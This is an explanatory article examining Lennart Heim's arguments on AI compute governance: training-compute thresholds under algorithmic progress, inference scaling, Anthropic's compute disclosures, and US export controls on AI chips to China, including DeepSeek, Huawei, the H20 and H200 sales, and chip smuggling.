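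Heim and Koessler also give reasons for raising the threshold that are unrelated to adaptation. Regulators cover many models only because those models might be dangerous, so the threshold should go up if tests show that models of a certain size pose little risk. Better algorithms also let startups and academics train capable models. Lowering the threshold as efficiency improves would therefore cover more and more organisations that can't easily afford to comply, and the regulator would have to supervise them all. Algorithmic progress is an argument for moving the threshold in both directions, which Heim and Koessler call a possible "regulatory dilemma".

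Heim and Koessler argue that cheaper hardware is no reason to lower the threshold, because it lets more developers afford 10^25 operations without changing what those operations can produce. It may be a reason to raise the threshold, to spare smaller firms, but a regulator who does so accepts more risk. The EU AI Act lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the developments that could justify changing the threshold, and Heim and Koessler suspect that its drafters may have misunderstood this point.

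A law could also tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, for instance by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. This would keep the number of regulated companies small. But Heim and Koessler estimate that the largest runs grow about fourfold a year. If algorithms also became six times as efficient in that time, a model just under the new threshold would be as capable as one that would have needed 24 times the original threshold a year earlier. Such a rule makes sense only if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, rather than from capabilities that are dangerous whoever has them.

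Heim and Koessler preferred that regulators review the threshold at least every couple of months. The EU has not changed its threshold nearly that often. In the United States, David Sacks raised another objection to a 10^25 FLOP threshold on 30 November 2026, saying that leading models used about 100 times as much compute, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic said that most of its models from that year had used less than a tenth of the compute Sacks gave for leading models.

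### Training at home

Rob Wiblin pressed the point furthest in the 2023 interview, saying that if algorithms keep improving, a model that once needed a supercomputer will eventually need only a home computer. A government would then have to monitor ordinary people's machines, which would be impractical and invasive. In their introduction, Wiblin and Harris put this "a decade or two" away and suggest that compute governance may be viable only until then.

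A rough calculation gives a similar range. One Nvidia A100, which has far more computing power than most homes, performs about 4 × 10^21 operations in a year at 40% of its rated speed. A run of 10^26 operations is 25,000 times larger. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and compute per dollar doubles every two years, someone with the same budget could close that gap in a little under five years. If algorithms improve by only 30% a year, it would take about 17 years. The calculation ignores practical obstacles, such as fitting the model into one chip's memory.

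The faster date is probably too early, because some improvements help large developers much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of six at about 10^15 operations, 28 at 10^17, and, by extrapolation, about 91 at the scale on which researchers introduced it in 2017. If much frontier progress is of this kind, an amateur can't expect to get all of it. This supports Heim's argument about the leaders' advantage, but it doesn't help the case for the thresholds, since developers near 10^25 or 10^26 operations work at the scale where the gains are large.

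Heim told Wiblin that permanently preventing access from spreading was a very high burden for AI governance to meet. He argued that controlling compute gains time, and that when amateurs can train a powerful model, governments and large companies will have better ones. Even a small improvement in measured performance, say from 89% to 90%, might make a big difference to what a model can do, and defenders would have it first. He also expected most people to have no interest in causing harm, much as most people who can buy a gun don't hurt anyone with one.

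He was vague about how much time this would give, speaking of a couple of years and then of decades. He was optimistic because the compute in the largest training runs was doubling every six months, while the trends that reduce the compute needed for a given model were slower. If Ho and colleagues are right, algorithmic progress is no longer slower, since doubling every six months is only a fourfold increase a year. The comparison was also of limited help because the growth of the largest runs affects how far ahead the leaders are, but not when an amateur can build a particular dangerous model.

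Much depends on whether a better model can protect people from a worse one. It plausibly can in computer security, where a defender with a stronger model may find and fix a flaw before anyone else discovers it. Defense looks much harder in biology because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one. They add that if advanced models are hard to control, defenders may not be able to rely on their own.

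Wiblin imagined "sentinel AIs" that watch the internet and fight off hostile systems too quickly for humans to follow. Heim thought the defence might be more manual, but he didn't claim to know. According to the interview's introduction, both men found the prospect more terrifying than reassuring, even though it might be the best option.

### Thinking for longer

A developer can also improve a trained model's results by letting it work longer on each problem, which uses more inference compute. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in this practice could derail regulation based on training compute thresholds.

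Ord distinguished inference at deployment from inference during training, when a company has a model produce long solutions and then trains a model on them. At deployment, somebody has to pay for the extra computing every time the model answers. That limits how many people can use the capability, and Ord thought it would reduce the impact of the first human-level systems. When the inference happens during training, the company pays for it once and keeps the improvement. A threshold can still catch this if the law counts the operations used to produce the solutions.

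Heim had discussed the same change at the end of 2024 in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview he gave with the historian Chris Miller. He called inference scaling a new paradigm that coexists with the old one. Larger models tend to be better at reasoning step by step, so training compute still matters. Inference also needs chips. If a model takes ten seconds to answer instead of one, it occupies those chips for ten times as long, and the same data centre can serve only about a tenth as many people.

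This is a good reply to the claim that inference scaling makes compute unimportant, but a much weaker defence of training thresholds. Heim was defending export controls, which restrict chips and so affect both training and inference, whereas a training threshold counts only training compute. He also said that the distinction between training and deployment would become "increasingly fuzzy", because developers already used finished models to create data and feedback for new ones. Just months earlier, he and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, which requires that distinction to be fairly sharp.

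He also acknowledged to the interviewer that it is hard to build a national security policy around specific capabilities, because any given capability gets easier to reach over time.

### What Anthropic's figures change

The best recent evidence comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who said in December 2026 that better algorithms had driven most of the growth in models' capabilities in recent years. This helps explain how most of that year's Claude models could stay below 10^26 operations. Many used considerably fewer, according to the passage backslashN quotes. But Kaplan also wrote that compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

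The first half of this is a clear case of the performance effect. In a March 2025 statement posted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Its models improved a great deal over the next year and a half, but most stayed under that threshold. Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

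This weakens the case for any fixed threshold, and for 10^26 in particular, but it does not show that training compute has stopped mattering. In backslashN's forum thread, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that methods found since then would reduce this to about 10^26. If that is roughly right, the most capable models may still be the ones with the largest training runs, which Heim's argument depends on.

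The disclosure also casts doubt on plans to verify an international agreement by monitoring large data centres. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal to let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were monitoring every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers thought, a smaller and more easily hidden cluster could be enough. Another commenter concluded that a pause under such an agreement could not last as long as planned.

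The second half of Kaplan's statement supports a different part of Heim's case. In the ChinaTalk interview, Heim said that efficiency gains often come from large-scale experiments, and that a developer short of compute can run fewer of them and so learns less. A company with ten times as much compute can also run ten times as many AI agents to help with its research. A modest final training run may therefore depend on a very large amount of earlier computing that isn't counted toward any threshold. Companies with the most compute would still tend to reach new capabilities first, as Pilz and colleagues predicted, even when the model that reaches them didn't have the largest training run.

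This lead is easier to lose than a lead in chips, because an idea can spread without the hardware used to find it. Heim said that someone who talked to the right people at parties in San Francisco could leave with methods that multiplied the value of their compute. For this reason, he wanted AI companies to improve their security while keeping research open within each company.

If a company's total compute matters more than the size of one run, regulators could measure the total instead. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a developer divides its compute among uses. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would go further by having each company log all its computing by workload. In their example, a company that agreed to slow down would cut the share of compute it uses to make models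 more capable from 66% to 20%. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat, but only with safeguards beyond the basic logs. Auditors would also have to judge which research counts as improving capabilities, which they don't have to do when counting the operations in a training run.

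## How does he judge US chip controls on China?

Governments have taken export controls further than any other part of compute governance. On 7 October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence to sell China the best AI chips or the machines to make them. Heim told Wiblin and Harris in 2023 that he was surer about the controls on machines than about those on chips. He thought it good for countries to depend on one another for advanced chips, since that gives them a reason to talk about what they build. He found the chip controls "more debatable" but favoured them on balance, although he would have preferred a treaty.

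The American government's stated reasons for the controls were China's military use of AI and its surveillance of the Uyghurs. Heim's own reason had more to do with safety. People who oppose slowing AI down often argue that China would then get ahead, and he thought this argument would no longer hold if China clearly couldn't catch up. Fewer developers would also have to agree on any rules. He added that ending the race with China would not solve the rest of the safety problem.

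### Why the controls should bite harder each year

Heim expected the controls to have little effect at first. China still had older chips, and he didn't think the controls stopped it from training the AI systems of 2023. But he said the controls would become "exponentially more effective over time", because chips improve and developers put more of them into each cluster.

Suppose the leading developer's chips double in speed every year, and so does the number of chips in its largest cluster. After four years the chips are 16 times as fast and there are 16 times as many of them. A rival who can still buy only the original chips would need

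16 × 16 = 256

times as many as the original cluster held. It would also have to power and cool them all, and to connect them over short enough cables.

The argument assumes that China's chips don't improve, but the first version of the rules allowed them to. When Wiblin asked whether China's largest models would fall steadily further behind, Heim said no, because the rules had a flaw.

### The flaw in the 2022 rule

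The rule covered a chip only if it was fast and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This rate, called interconnect bandwidth, matters when thousands of chips train one model. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, so the company sold versions in China that calculated just as fast but exchanged data at about 400 gigabytes per second.

Heim estimated that this made training a leading model 10% more expensive, or perhaps 30% "if you're really lucky". A country that thinks AI is important will pay that. He wanted the cost to rise tenfold or more. The rule also did not limit a chip's speed as long as its interconnect stayed slow, so Nvidia could have kept selling China faster chips every year.

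Officials included interconnect in the rule because a limit on speed alone would cover gaming cards and, within five years, might cover a MacBook. Heim sympathised, since he was worried about the supercomputer rather than the chip. But the same chip can go into a small cluster or a huge one.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the interconnect test. The main measure became "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The limit is 4,800. The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit, and the H800, the slower-linked version of the H100, scores about 15,800. Another test limits performance relative to the chip's area, so that a manufacturer can't divide a powerful chip into several small ones that each pass.

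Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Heim and his colleague Ashley Lin write that it was 6.7 times slower than the H100. The H20 therefore scored about 2,400.

### DeepSeek

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a model about as good as GPT-4, for $5.6 million. In January it released R1, a reasoning model. Technology shares fell, and many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Heim responded within days in a post he wrote with Sihao Huang, another policy researcher.

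Heim and Huang thought it was too early to judge the controls. They dated the first real restrictions to October 2023. DeepSeek had trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, which it could buy because of the flaw in the original rule. Chinese companies were also still using data centres from before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips each. The test would come when they had to replace those chips, or when a new model needed 100,000 chips.

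They also argued that a single training run is a poor measure of a chip shortage. AI companies typically use 60–80% of their compute for deployment. A company short of chips can still train one excellent model, but it will have trouble serving large numbers of people, and it can run fewer experiments and produce less synthetic data for the next model.

One piece of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as admitting to a fourfold compute disadvantage. But in the words they quote, Liang says his side needs four times the computing power to get comparable results, which describes less efficient methods, not a smaller stock of chips. His other remark is more relevant. He said the company's problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end chips".

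Critics argued that the controls had backfired because scarcity had forced DeepSeek to become efficient. Heim and Lin replied that American companies with plenty of chips also work constantly on efficiency, and that if scarcity produced better research, poor startups would lead the field. This doesn't fully answer the critics, who need only claim that a shortage pushes an already capable company towards more efficient methods. Their better point is that DeepSeek was not very short of chips. It had built a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the restrictions, and finding ways to save compute takes many experiments, which themselves use compute. If so, V3 is poor evidence for either side.

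Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the Chinese labs' shortage partly to export controls and partly to limited capital, so lifting the controls would not eliminate it.

### Total compute instead of the best model

In April 2025 Heim predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but that this would not matter very much. Many supporters of the controls would have avoided such a forecast, which he made in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary first published by ChinaTalk. He compared chips to production lines. A manufacturer with only a few can still make a flagship product, but can't make it in large numbers or try out many new designs.

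On this view, the advantage that matters is how much AI a country can put to work. Heim asked readers to imagine AI systems as remote employees whose number depends on the supply of chips. In a chart in the commentary, the United States has 77% of compute and China has 12%, a ratio of about six to one, although the figure in the text is "roughly 10 times".

His forecast about models was close. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between American and Chinese models at two or three months in 2026, down from 12–14 months, and argues from this that denying China compute doesn't preserve a lead in models. Heim had already conceded most of that. Chinese researchers are less confident than the figure suggests. According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, scientists from Alibaba, Tencent and several startups at a Beijing conference put the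 chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%, and blamed the shortage of compute.

The evidence supports the claim about deployment less well. If China lacked the chips to serve many users, its models should have kept a small share of the world market. Yet their share of tokens, the pieces of text that models process, rose from about 1% in 2025 to about 30% in 2026, according to FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026). FDD Action campaigns for tighter controls, so it has no obvious reason to overstate the success of Chinese models.

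Heim doesn't consider one answer to this in his commentary. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so anybody can run the models, and an American company may be doing so on American chips. Such use adds to China's share of tokens without using any Chinese compute. That is consistent with Heim's claim about capacity, but not with his expectation that a chip shortage would limit China's influence abroad, because a developer that gives its model away doesn't need many chips to reach users around the world.

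American companies still spend far more than Chinese ones. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. According to Brookings, the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026.

### Huawei's chips

According to Heim, most of China's domestic AI chips in early 2025 came from a mistake by TSMC in Taiwan, which had made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through an intermediary, in breach of the controls. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing. Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two, so the batch was enough for at most 1.5 million 910Cs. Heim estimated that the whole batch was equivalent to about a million H100s. He judged the chips to be about four years behind the best American ones, and thought it might take 300,000 910Cs to match 100,000 of Nvidia's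 B200s.

He expected much less from China's own factories. In August 2025 he said Huawei planned to make 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Lennart Heim on the Nvidia Huawei gap* (2025).

AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) challenges the part of the policy Heim had been surest about. The controls keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, but Chinese manufacturers own several hundred older deep-ultraviolet machines and have learned to make near-frontier chips with them. AEI judged that these machines could almost certainly print millions of high-end dies in 2026. At two dies per accelerator, even 2 million dies would make up to a million accelerators, five times Heim's figure for 2025. AEI accepts the need for controls but wants tighter limits on buying and upgrading the older machines.

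Printing a die isn't the same as getting one that works, however. Epoch AI reports that for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, Huawei reduced each die from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, probably because it now relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC instead of TSMC. Defects fall at random across a wafer, so the share of working dies drops exponentially with their size:

share that work = e^(−area × defects per unit of area).

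At an illustrative rate of 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger dies would work, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. Huawei gives up computing power per chip to throw fewer chips away. This roughly matches Heim's prediction that controls impose costs but do not create absolute barriers.

Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China finds difficult to make. The US restricted exports of this memory in December 2024, but the plan had been public since July and Chinese companies had stocked up. Heim called this and several similar episodes "too little, too late".

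### Selling the H20 and the H200

The H20 was weak for training but good for deployment because it had fast memory. A model has to fetch its weights from memory for each token it writes, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Reasoning models made memory speed more important because they write long answers. In early 2025, Heim and both sets of co-authors asked the government to address the H20.

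The Trump administration stopped the sales in April 2025 but reversed that decision in the summer. By August it had agreed to license them in return for 15% of the revenue. Analysts who spoke to Fortune (2025) saw the arrangement as a by-product of trade talks with Beijing.

Nvidia argues that a ban gives the Chinese market to Huawei, while sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. According to Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s H20 AI Chip Ban Was Reportedly Lifted*, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the same case. Heim replied that Nvidia was about to ship between 700,000 and a million H20s to China in 2025, compared with Huawei's 200,000 Ascends. Huawei could not have filled a gap of that size, so the sales would mostly add to China's compute instead of displacing Huawei's chips.

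That answers the argument for 2025, but the answer gets weaker as Huawei's output grows. Heim also said that software matters more than a chip's specifications for dominating the market, and that Huawei's software was years behind Nvidia's. This partly supports Nvidia's position, since Chinese engineers who keep writing software for Nvidia's chips have less reason to improve Huawei's tools.

That same August, the Chinese government was discouraging companies from using H20s, above all for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). China can therefore choose not to depend on American chips even when the United States is willing to sell them.

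In January 2026 the administration went further and opened the way for exports of the H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Licence applications had faced a presumption of denial, but officials would now review them case by case under strict conditions, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Alongside this change, the administration imposed a 25% tariff on advanced chips that pass through the United States on their way to foreign customers, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

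The rule caps sales to China at 50% of the volume sold in the United States. Heim estimated that this would allow sales of about a million chips, enough to give China as much computing power legally as he thought it had got from TSMC's mistake. But Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November, about 4% of Heim's maximum.

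### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies have obtained far more chips by other routes. In his April 2025 commentary, Heim wrote that even the highest estimates of smuggling were typically in the tens of thousands of chips, far fewer than TSMC's 3 million dies. Those estimates now look much too low. Grunewald reports allegations that one network moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China, and *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, from Tom's Hardware, cites analysts who put the total at up to 1.5 million.

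The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. It rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the American government's request, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips, though it later said it had located "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said for years that there was no evidence of chip smuggling. In November 2026 Nvidia began investigating him over a relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and he left the job soon after.

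Renting chips is a separate problem because it was generally legal when Grunewald wrote, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to address both problems with the AI Diffusion Framework, which extended licensing to most of the world and capped how many chips many countries could buy. Heim and Huang thought it should "help plug some gaps" if the government could implement it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework but had not formally repealed it by mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). Around the start of June 2026, officials clarified that the older restrictions also apply to Chinese-linked companies based abroad, according to DPA's *US moves to close China loophole in chip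 export curbs* (2026).

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, enforcing rules that covered both might have left China with little more than half the compute it has. That supports both Heim's view that the controls can have a large effect and his complaint that the government has run them badly. He and Lin had asked for more money and technical staff for the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. They thought it promising that Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for commerce secretary, said he was "thrilled" to strengthen the bureau. By November 2026, many members of Congress blamed Lutnick for weak enforcement, according to *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026).

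### The rules in December 2026

Officials disagree about whether the problem is the rules or their enforcement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox News in November, "We have all the rules we need." Two weeks later Kevin Hassett, another of President Trump's economic advisers, said the government would tighten the controls if it confirmed that the most advanced chips had reached China (Bloomberg, *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says*, 2026).

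Without waiting for that, lawmakers moved in July to put three bills on the subject into the annual defence bill, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The H200 would stay under case-by-case review.

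Heim's 2023 reasoning implies that which chips a ban leaves on sale matters more than when the ban begins. Each time Washington licenses a newer chip, China's starting point moves forward, and the widening gap he predicted has to begin again from there. The Chip Security Act would add location checks, which address smuggling but not rental. The third bill, the Match Act, would tighten limits on chipmaking machines, the kind of control Heim was surest about from the start.
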